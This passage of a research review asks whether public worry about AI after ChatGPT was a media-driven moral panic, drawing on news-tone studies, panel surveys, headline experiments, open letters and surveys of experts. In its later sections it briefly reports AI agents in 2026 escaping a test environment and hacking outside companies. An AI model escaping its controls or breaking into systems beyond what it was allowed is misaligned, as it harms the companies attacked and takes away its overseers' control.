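Over a longer period the change looks much smaller. Paluch (2026), in *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, used software to score 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets by their positive and negative words. Tone became more negative by 0.031 standard deviations a year. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical article is from the average, so the total decline over seven years was only about a fifth of that distance. Left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets all became more negative at about the same rate. Language about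 the future became slightly more positive.

Paluch found no significant change in the overall trend in tone when ChatGPT appeared, but this does not contradict Ryazanov and colleagues' findings. Paluch compared the 30 days before the release with the 30 days after it, a period that ended in late December 2022, before coverage rose sharply. A linear trend over seven years would also miss a few months of alarmed coverage in 2023 if the tone later recovered.

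These figures mean little unless we know how negative other news is. Piper and Pearman compared AI articles with 4,000 others that turned up in their search but were not mainly about AI. They estimated that 33.1% of AI articles in North America were negative, against 40.8% of the others. In China, India and the Middle East, between 12.8% and 14.7% of AI articles were negative, which was also no higher than the share for other news from the same regions.

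North American articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary message about AI. The gap shrank by two thirds, to 5.0 points, once Piper and Pearman allowed for the more negative tone of North American news in general. This counts against the idea that American journalists singled out AI for alarm. However, the figures combine almost three years of articles, so a more alarmed period in 2023 might not show up in them.

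A negative article about AI is not necessarily a fearful one. A reporter may doubt that a chatbot works as advertised without suggesting that it is dangerous. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil that found coverage more critical and nuanced than researchers had assumed.

### Coverage of catastrophe

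Only a small part of AI coverage is about catastrophe. Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in 7.2% of the 16,312 articles that reported harms, which is less than 3% of all the AI articles they analysed. They defined existential risk broadly, to cover human extinction, loss of control leading to war, and AI that acts against human interests. The table shows how often the articles reported each kind of harm. An article could report more than one.

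| Kind of harm | Share of articles reporting harms |
|---|---|
| Societal, including job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, including child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The software that sorted the harms was only moderately reliable, with an average F1 score of 0.60 across a longer list of categories. Allaham and colleagues kept the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the harms that human coders identified. Even if it missed 30% of the existential harms and wrongly included none, their true share would be only about 10%.

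Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% compared with 6.8%). They differed more clearly over other harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a related study of six countries, found that right-leaning American outlets reported most often on malicious use of AI, while left-leaning ones concentrated on its social, economic and environmental effects. Like the public, news outlets across the political spectrum reported dangers from AI but emphasised different ones.

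British newspapers gave extinction more attention in the spring of 2023. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025) reports 196 articles about AI as an existential threat in 33 newspapers in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The weekly number grew over the period and peaked in May. Horváthová also cites a study by Roe and Perkins of British headlines from the first five months of 2023, 37% of which conveyed "impending danger". That category is wider than extinction, but the figure suggests that headlines could be more frightening than AI coverage as a whole.

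Most of the 196 articles mentioned existential risk only in passing. Horváthová chose five for close reading:

- The Daily Mail used words such as "sinister" and "catastrophic", asked whether people were creating a monster that would enslave them, and suggested abandoning AI development.
- The Independent reported the Center for AI Safety's comparison of AI with nuclear war, mostly by quoting prominent supporters.
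- The Guardian published an opinion piece that called talk of extinction "silly" and "a distraction".
- The Times ran a piece by two Oxford professors on six ways to contain AI, which ended optimistically.
- The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, mentioned an "existential threat" briefly before discussing disinformation and the effects on Scottish industry.

Even these articles said little about how AI might cause extinction. They usually quoted a famous person's warning and then changed the subject. Horváthová openly opposes the focus on distant catastrophe, which may have influenced the choice and reading of the articles. But the sample shows why the number of "existential risk" articles is a poor measure of alarm, since the Daily Mail's warning and the Guardian's dismissal count equally.

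Studies of news coverage in other countries suggest a similar pattern. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that in Sweden, articles about short-term risks, such as racial bias in facial recognition, increased more than articles about long-term risks after January 2023. Most of the articles made no central argument about risk. In *Hallucinating a political future*, Yadlin and Marciano (2024) looked at international coverage on the dates when reporting on ChatGPT peaked. They found political fears about people as well as machines, including fears of exploitation, propaganda and deeper political division.

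British coverage in early 2023 therefore gives some support to Weiss-Blatt's account of editors competing for the most frightening headline, but the account is a poor description of AI coverage in general. Between 2022 and 2024, articles that reported harms were more than three times as likely to mention economic risks, such as job losses, as existential ones.

### Whether coverage fell back and rose again

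The available counts show a jump in 2023 but do not establish what happened afterward. None of them runs past December 2024, and *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes large-scale research on how people discuss AI as still "relatively small".

| Measure | Spring 2023 | After the spring of 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI coverage | About six times the earlier level | Short spikes passed, but the overall trend is unclear | Unknown |
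| Negative share | Higher on popular news sites | Slightly more negative in the long-run trend to 2024 | Unknown |
| Catastrophe | Peak in British newspapers in May | Small share of coverage to October 2024, with no trend available | Unknown |

The British peak in May is weak evidence of a spike because Horváthová's search ended on 30 May, and coverage could have kept growing in June. The Center for AI Safety published its statement that same day, so the search would have missed most of the reaction to it.

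Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything ◕‿◕*, writes that the peak of the excitement over chatbots "seems to have passed". This judgement covers inflated promises as well as fears. Bareis read company websites, public statements and New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024, but did not count articles over time.

In the drug scare, magazine coverage nearly tripled in 1986 and lost 93% of that increase the next year. AI coverage rose more steeply, but no count shows whether it then collapsed too. If it did while worry persisted, the test for volatility would be partly met. Even a collapse after 2023 would not have settled whether the worry was volatile, since drug coverage recovered and public concern about drugs peaked two years later.

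Repeating an old search would not be enough to extend the counts to 2026, because journalists' vocabulary for AI has changed. Paluch warns that a search for "artificial intelligence" may miss later articles that refer only to ChatGPT or "generative AI". The count could then fall even if coverage did not. Searching for "AI" instead could inflate later counts, because more articles about banks, schools and films mention it in passing. A fair comparison would use the same outlets throughout, update the search terms and measure articles about AI risk as a share of all articles.

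Even a reliable increase in coverage of AI risk would not show that journalists had become more alarmist, because there may have been more to report. AI systems broke into outside computers in 2026, and a newspaper that covered each break-in as calmly as it had covered earlier failures would still have printed more about danger. Dividing the number of articles by the number of harmful incidents may not correct for this, because the AI Incident Database, a public record of such incidents, draws many of its entries from newspaper articles. More reporting can therefore increase both numbers, even if AI is causing no more harm.

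## Whether news coverage changes people's views of AI

News coverage helped people hear about ChatGPT, but the most thorough study of whether there was a moral panic found no sign that coverage changed what they thought of it. In Cohen's account, the media play a central part in spreading alarm. Worry about AI and news coverage of it jumped in the same year, but ChatGPT itself could have caused both.

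Panel surveys and experiments can test the media's influence better than repeated polls can. In a panel survey, researchers question the same people more than once and check whether those who saw more coverage changed their views more. This captures ordinary news reading, but people choose their own news, and those already worried about AI may choose differently from others. Researchers can avoid this problem with an experiment, in which they decide at random who reads a frightening article, but experiments usually show only how people react to something they have just read.

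### A Dutch search for a moral panic

Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, tried to observe a panic over ChatGPT in the Netherlands as it formed. They predicted that, over time, news outlets would write more about ChatGPT, describe its effect on society as larger, and become more negative. They expected the public's views to follow, with the heaviest readers changing most. To test this, they collected 2,056 articles from 17 Dutch print and online outlets, published between January and October 2023, and surveyed the same people about ChatGPT four times over those months.

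Software translated into English every sentence that mentioned ChatGPT, then labelled each one positive, neutral or negative. An article's tone was its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones, so it could range from −1 to 1. As a check, a human coder labelled 100 of the sentences. Agreement with the software was 0.78, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

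Nobody recorded which articles each person read, so Dubèl and colleagues estimated it. Respondents reported how many days a week they usually used each outlet. The researchers combined these answers with the articles from the four weeks before each survey:

exposure to tone = sum over all outlets of (days of use per week × number of articles × average tone)

Suppose someone read a newspaper five days a week, and it published 20 articles with an average tone of −0.1. The newspaper would contribute 5 × 20 × −0.1 = −10 to the person's score. A website the person used twice a week, with 10 articles averaging +0.2, would contribute +4, for a total of −6. To measure how much coverage each person was exposed to, the researchers left out tone and took the logarithm of the sum.

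The coverage did not develop as predicted. The number of articles rose at first and then gradually declined, with a slight downward trend over the ten months. Average tone stayed flat, though the share of negative sentences fell a little and the share of neutral ones grew. Descriptions of ChatGPT's effect on society showed no trend either, but the measures were crude. One simply compared the number of "strong" and "weak" words in sentences about ChatGPT.

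The table shows respondents' average answers. Only people who had heard of ChatGPT answered the last two questions.

| Survey in 2023 | Had heard of ChatGPT | Effect on society (1 = none, 7 = large) | Society will be (1 = worse, 7 = better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 56% | 4.83 | 3.58 |
| March–April | 73% | 5.17 | 3.32 |
| July–August | 84% | 5.09 | 3.54 |
| September–October | 88% | 5.11 | 3.59 |

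Dubèl and colleagues concluded that people came to expect AI to have a smaller and slightly better effect on society. In their statistical model, the expected size of the effect fell by 0.09 standard deviations from one survey to the next, and the expected direction improved by 0.07. Each change is about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

The averages are less reassuring, because people came to expect a larger and worse effect from AI between the first two surveys. Their views of whether the effect would be good or bad then recovered, but they still expected a larger effect than they had at the start. The model does not show this because it compares each answer with the same person's previous one, so the first survey serves only as a starting point. The downward trend it finds in expected size probably reflects a jump in the spring that did not continue, rather than a steady fall.

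There may have been a small scare in the spring of 2023, around the time of the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Or the people answering may have changed. The share who had heard of ChatGPT grew by 17 points between the first two surveys, and the newcomers may have been more sceptical from the start.

*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from the two months after its release. The discussion became more critical mainly because sceptics joined it, while early users largely kept their opinions. People with programming or mathematical jobs tended to join early and speak well of ChatGPT, while people who wrote for a living joined later and were more doubtful.

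The Dutch dip was too small to call a panic, even if it reflected a real change in people's views. It was only a quarter of a point, and most of it had disappeared by the summer.

### What Dutch readers took from the news

Exposure to coverage helped people learn that ChatGPT existed. Among people who had not yet heard of it, the model predicted that 54% of those with exposure one standard deviation above average would learn about it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those one standard deviation below. The model adjusted for age, education, television news, social media use and enthusiasm for technology.

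Exposure to news coverage had no detectable effect on whether people expected a better or worse society. One standard deviation more negative coverage was associated with a shift of 0.01 standard deviations towards expecting a worse society, and the same increase in positive coverage with a shift of 0.04 towards expecting a better one. Both shifts could easily be due to chance. Allowing for statistical error, the effect of negative coverage could have been as large as 0.09 standard deviations, or only about an eighth of a point on the seven-point scale.

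That range assumes that the exposure scores are accurate, but they are rough. Respondents reported their usual reading only once, in the panel's first survey, and someone who opens a newspaper every day may skip every article about chatbots. Translation errors add more noise, and such noise generally makes a real effect look smaller. Still, the reported reading habits predicted who would hear of ChatGPT, so the measure had some value.

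The sample also limits the findings. The survey company selected respondents from its online panel to match the population on age, sex, education and region, rather than at random. After quality checks, the first survey about ChatGPT had 1,212 respondents and the last had 750, a loss of 38%. If people with strong feelings about technology were more or less likely to drop out, the averages could be misleading.

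The study also provides little evidence about AI risk as such. It covers one chatbot in one country over ten months, and a person could expect ChatGPT to be harmless but still fear later systems. Dubèl and colleagues did not measure hostility towards OpenAI or anyone else, so they tested only part of what a moral panic involves. They also note that they could not test whether the media drive panics, because they found no panic.

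They offer three possible reasons for the absence of a moral panic. ChatGPT may threaten skilled workers more than the vulnerable groups that earlier panics were about. Journalists and politicians may have learned to handle new technology more calmly. Or the panic may not have happened yet, because few children were using chatbots in 2023. The last explanation is the hardest to disprove, but it has become more interesting since then, because by 2026 majorities of both Democrats and Republicans expected AI to harm children's safety online.

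### Other studies that followed the same people

An earlier American panel study did find a link between news and opinion, but it was with greater support for AI, the opposite of a panic. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues interviewed 1,936 adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. People who followed technology news almost every day became more supportive of AI than people who rarely followed it, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. News coverage between the two interviews was mostly favourable, with 55% of articles presenting AI as progress and 33% presenting it as an out-of-control danger.

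This suggests that people's views move towards whichever message they see more often. If so, mostly negative coverage should make regular readers more negative. The Dutch results do not contradict this, because the tone of coverage there hardly changed. But people who follow technology news tend to like technology, and they might have grown more enthusiastic in 2020 whatever they read. Brewer and colleagues allowed for each person's earlier opinion of AI, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

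Their first survey also asked what came to mind when people thought about AI. Although the coverage was mostly favourable, 13% mentioned a danger and only 9% mentioned progress. More than a fifth of those who mentioned a danger talked about AI taking over or ending the world. Another 11% of respondents named science fiction, often the Terminator films. Many people therefore already associated AI with danger almost three years before ChatGPT, and the news was not the only source of that association. Watching more science fiction did not, on its own, predict a change in support for AI.

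Reading AI news can also produce both trust and fear in the same person, according to an American survey by Nah and colleagues described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes. If that happened in the Netherlands, the two effects could have cancelled out and left average judgements unchanged.

First-hand use also influences people's views of AI, perhaps more than news does. In *Changes in public perception of AI in healthcare after exposure to ChatGPT*, Danish researchers compared people's opinions before and after ChatGPT's release. At the start, 37% were unsure whether AI in healthcare did more good or harm, and only 3.3% expected more harm. Among the unsure, the odds of coming to see a net benefit were about three times as high for people exposed to ChatGPT use as for others. The researchers did not assign people to use ChatGPT, so those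 already warming to AI may have been the first to try it. Healthcare is also one of the areas where people are most optimistic about AI.

Familiarity may instead make people feel less strongly either way. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. They reported growing more dependent on AI, while their positive and negative attitudes towards it both weakened. Negative attitudes rose slightly at first, from 3.45 to 3.54, and then dropped to 3.17. This resembles the last part of Grady and Castro's cycle. But the sample is small, and the researchers did not measure news reading. National polls over the same years found no such decline in worry.

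### Experiments with warnings of catastrophe

The largest experiments on this question found that frightening headlines made people slightly more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi ran three of these experiments in 2024 and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

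Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

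Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines compared with reading nothing.

| What participants rated | Scale | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
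| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Researchers who run many tests will get some striking results by chance. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this, only three effects in the table were statistically significant: the two on existential harm on the five-point scale, and the +0.18 on immediate harm. The effect of +0.28 is a real but small change, equal to 7% of the scale's range. The same question on a ten-point scale gave a weaker result.

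Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, and found no consistent evidence that it does. The one result in that direction, the drop of 0.42 in the May experiment, narrowly missed significance and did not appear again in June. In every group, people also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Warnings of extinction therefore seem to add a little to existing worries without replacing them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that governments and funders could be distracted even if individuals are not.

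Studies by people who campaign about extinction risk have found larger effects. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, showed each of 350 Americans one of seven real news articles or videos about AI and extinction. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Items from The Economist and CNN had the most effect, and two from Fox News had the least.

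These results are weaker evidence than those of Hoes and Gilardi because there was no comparison group and only 50 people viewed each item. Participants also answered the same question before and after watching a warning, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) has the same weaknesses. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people at a talk at Harvard University. Nate Soares gave the talk himself, presenting the argument of his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The audience's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The audience was unusual, since its average before the talk was already far above the 16.2% average in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. After an hour on the subject, 61% gave the same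 answer as before.

Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. *Between AI fear and digital agency*, a survey experiment with 1,800 people, similarly found that material about AI-generated political content made people more sensitive to risk, especially those who knew less about AI.

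If warnings mostly affect people new to the subject, news coverage should have influenced views most in early 2023, when many people were first hearing about chatbots. Pew's results fit this pattern, although people's own use of ChatGPT could also explain them.

Extinction is not an especially persuasive subject, though. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them in every demographic group, and that jobs and children had the most. A campaign or newspaper that wanted to spread alarm would probably do better to focus on chatbots that harm teenagers than on extinction.

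All of these experiments measured people's reactions soon after they saw the material. An effect that disappears within a week could not explain worry that has lasted since 2023, unless new warnings kept renewing it. Only the Harvard audience encountered counterarguments like those in ordinary news. The experiments show that warnings can increase fear of AI, but they did not measure how much of the public's fear came from warnings.

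### Why coverage seemed to matter more for drugs

In the American drug scare, by contrast, press coverage appeared to account for very large swings in opinion. Fan (1996), in *News media framing sets public opinion*, compared news coverage from 1985 to 1994 with the share of Americans who named drugs as the country's most important problem. How often the press described drugs as a crisis could explain the changes in that share, while other coverage of drugs contributed almost nothing. Fan also found that public opinion had only a weak effect on coverage.

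Some of the contrast with the Dutch study comes from what the researchers measured. Fan's polls asked which problem mattered most, while Dubèl and colleagues asked whether ChatGPT would make society better or worse. News can make people think about an issue more without changing their opinion of it. The Dutch result on awareness fits this explanation, since the news did affect whether people had ChatGPT in mind at all. Jasperson, Shah and colleagues (1998), in *Framing and the Public Agenda*, also studied an issue's importance, using a similar method to examine large shifts in the share of Americans who named the federal budget as the top problem.

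American journalists also repeatedly called drugs a crisis, while Dutch articles about ChatGPT became slightly more neutral over the months of the study. If only crisis language changes opinion, as Fan found, Dutch readers had little to react to. This may also explain why the number of magazine articles about drugs peaked in 1986, three years before public concern did, since a simple count includes calm articles as well as alarming ones. For AI, the sixfold growth in coverage after ChatGPT's release would then matter less than how much of it presented AI as an emergency.

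The Dutch result does not prove that the press is harmless, because Dubèl and colleagues compared heavy and light readers and would have missed a rise in worry that affected both groups equally. This could have happened if every outlet had carried the same warning and people had passed it on to friends who never read a newspaper. Fan compared national totals over time, which would detect such a rise but would not prove that the press created it, since a third event may affect both the press and the public. For example, President Bush's televised address on drugs in September 1989 was news in itself, and millions of people could watch it without relying on journalists.

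The closest AI equivalent to the question Fan studied would let people name the danger themselves. The Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. According to its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (existential risk), the share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The group suspects the latest rise came from advances in AI and from media attention to AI systems that escaped control that summer.

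Each survey had only about 300 respondents from an opt-in panel, which is too weak a sample to support the title's claim about "the US public". The Observatory puts little weight on the exact figure. The direction of the change is more believable because the group asked the same question each time. It suggests that AI has become much more prominent in people's thinking about extinction. But by July 2026, very few people had named technology in response to Gallup's broader question about the country's problems.

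## Warnings and denials by scientists, companies and politicians

Prominent people issued stronger warnings about AI in 2026 than in 2023, and more of them ran the companies that build it. But people in authority still disagreed about how serious the danger was and what to do about it. In Cohen's account of a moral panic, politicians and accredited experts join in the alarm, and the alarm usually passes. Some governments lost interest in the danger of AI around 2025, but strong warnings returned the next year.

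Public statements show when influential people chose to raise the alarm and who agreed with them, but they are poor evidence of how many other people felt the same way.

### Open letters from 2015 to 2026

The table lists the main collective statements. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task.

| Date | Statement | What the signers wanted | Who signed |
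|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Open letter on research priorities (Future of Life Institute) | More research on making AI reliable and beneficial | Thousands, including many AI researchers, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk |
| March 2023 | Pause letter (Future of Life Institute) | A pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems | More than 25,000 by May 2023, including Musk and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio |
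| May 2023 | Extinction statement (Center for AI Safety) | Priority for reducing extinction risk, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds, including Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence (Future of Life Institute) | A ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 800 at launch, including Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry |
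| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | US support for an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI | 1,134 employees of AI companies on the first day |

The demands did not grow steadily. The extinction statement was a single sentence that proposed no specific policy, so people who disagreed about policy could sign it. The 2025 statement went furthest by calling for a ban. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for the technical and legal tools to slow AI development if needed, but not for a slowdown yet.

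The bigger change was that the signatories of the 2026 letter included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI also supported the letter as a company, but its statement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said only that the world might need to slow AI "at some point in the future".

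Signature counts are a poor measure of concern. Anyone could sign the pause letter, but only employees of leading AI companies could sign the 2026 one, so the drop from 25,000 names to about 1,100 does not mean that fewer people were worried. Nobody counted the people who read the 2026 letter and chose not to sign. The total also rose quickly. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, gave a total of 1,134 for 28 July. A day later it was over 1,200, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and by 2 August Willison (2026) put it at 1,324. The 17% increase in five days probably happened because the letter reached more people, not because AI workers became more afraid.

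People can also sign the same text for different reasons. In comments published with the letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI builds ever better AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted to make it widely known that companies might need to coordinate. Christian Ryan of Anthropic wrote about protecting the liberties of the free world. Gao's comment is close to the language of a panic, but Schulman's is about practical planning.

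Many of these warnings come from the people who make AI, and some critics therefore suspect a commercial motive.

### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers are better evidence of expert opinion than open letters, because the organisers choose whom to ask and know how many people did not reply. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, which surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results. The group emailed everyone it could find who had published at six leading AI venues the year before and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%, down from 17% in 2022 and 21% in 2016.

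Each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction and a separate question about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the answers. "Disempowerment" here means a permanent and severe loss of power by the human species.

| Outcome to which researchers gave a probability | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 15.7% | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
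| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 20.5% | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | Not asked | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| The long-run effect of AI that outperforms people is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Median 5%, mean 14% | Median 5%, mean 9% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities. The answers in the first two rows also conflict, because extinction from losing control of AI is only one kind of extinction from AI and should not be rated more likely than extinction from AI in general. Different researchers answered each question, and the wording about control probably brought a vivid danger to mind.

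Researchers' estimates of extinction risk hardly changed between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT's release, both 2023 letters and the 14-point jump in public concern came between those dates. Only 149 people answered the general extinction question in 2022, so a change of up to about four points in the mean could have gone undetected. But on the question about long-run effects, which had far more respondents, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier.

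According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was also the same in 2016 as in 2023, which counts against the idea that the alarm of 2023 created the experts' fears. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, who put the chance that superintelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. That figure can't be compared with the 5%, because "bad" covers much more than extinction, but it shows that experts were worried well before the first open letter.

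If researchers saw no more danger in late 2023 than in mid-2022, as their steady estimates suggest, new expert judgements about extinction cannot explain why the public became more worried. People may instead have heard for the first time what researchers had believed for years, or worried about something else, such as their jobs.

Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suspect that the surveys lean towards alarm, for instance because people who fear AI may be more willing to answer. AI Impacts replies that its invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. More persuasively, researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so an influx of committed campaigners did not produce that figure.

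It is less clear that the 5% is a considered estimate. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers put the question, and were much lower when the graduates first saw the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, but many may still have written "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Even that answer would contradict the claim that experts dismiss the danger.

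*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study it. Of the experts surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but someone could agree with that without thinking catastrophe is likely.

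AI Impacts had not released the results of its 2024 survey by October 2025, so the series does not yet show whether estimates rose with the more capable systems of 2025 and 2026. There are signs of growing unease elsewhere. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked researchers which speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, only 35% chose slower, while 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster. The two surveys differ in wording and respondents, so they don't show how much opinion moved.

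### Experts compared with the public

Whether experts worry less than the public depends on the question. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to each rate 15 descriptions, chosen at random from 71, of things AI might do, such as creating many jobs or considering humans a threat. On average, the experts thought these developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risks less weight, relative to benefits, in their overall judgement of AI.

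The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) found the opposite pattern when it asked about a specific disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median probability was 62% among AI experts, 70% among "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of predicting events) and 35% among the public. The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

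These results are compatible if experts expect AI to have larger effects than the public does, both good and bad. Someone who rates AI as beneficial because they think it will transform medicine can also expect it to cause a fatal accident in a power grid. Members of the public may worry a great deal about AI without thinking it powerful enough to cause such an accident. The experts also differed between surveys, as Brauner and colleagues questioned academics, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also includes people from industry, policy researchers and economists.

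Experts on the panel gave much lower probabilities for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. This fivefold difference makes calls to slow AI development easier to understand. The panel may be moving towards expecting the rapid scenario. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

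In Grace and colleagues' survey, 55% of AI researchers thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. This gives some support to commentators who see a panic. But the same population of researchers put the median chance of human extinction or disempowerment at 5% or more. They seem to have believed both that the danger was real and that most people misunderstood it.

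### Did official attention fade after 2023?

Politicians took up warnings about extinction within months of the 2023 letters. In September that year Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite this as evidence that fear of catastrophe was already influencing policy. They also point to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models. The Center for AI Safety helped draft the bill, and the state's governor vetoed it in 2024.

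By early 2025 some governments had changed their tone on AI risk, which could be read as a sign that a panic had run its course. JD Vance, the US vice president, told a summit in Paris that February that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The same week, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

Legislators, however, kept talking about AI. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries and found that they rose 21% between 2023 and 2024, and ninefold since 2016. The count covers every kind of mention, including speeches that welcome AI, so it measures attention rather than worry. It could easily have risen while talk about catastrophe fell.

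The warnings resumed in the summer of 2026. In early July the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. *Pacing the Frontier* followed at the end of the month. On 2 September the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey of current and former national security officials. A majority thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would tolerate for the sake of leading the world in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which organised three of the open letters, supported the survey, so its subject is unsurprising. But the respondents included retired senior military officers, who do not usually sign such letters.

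Several personal warnings followed a week later. A senior researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). On 12 September Amodei published an essay in favour of slowing AI, and the heads of other large AI companies soon supported a slowdown (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

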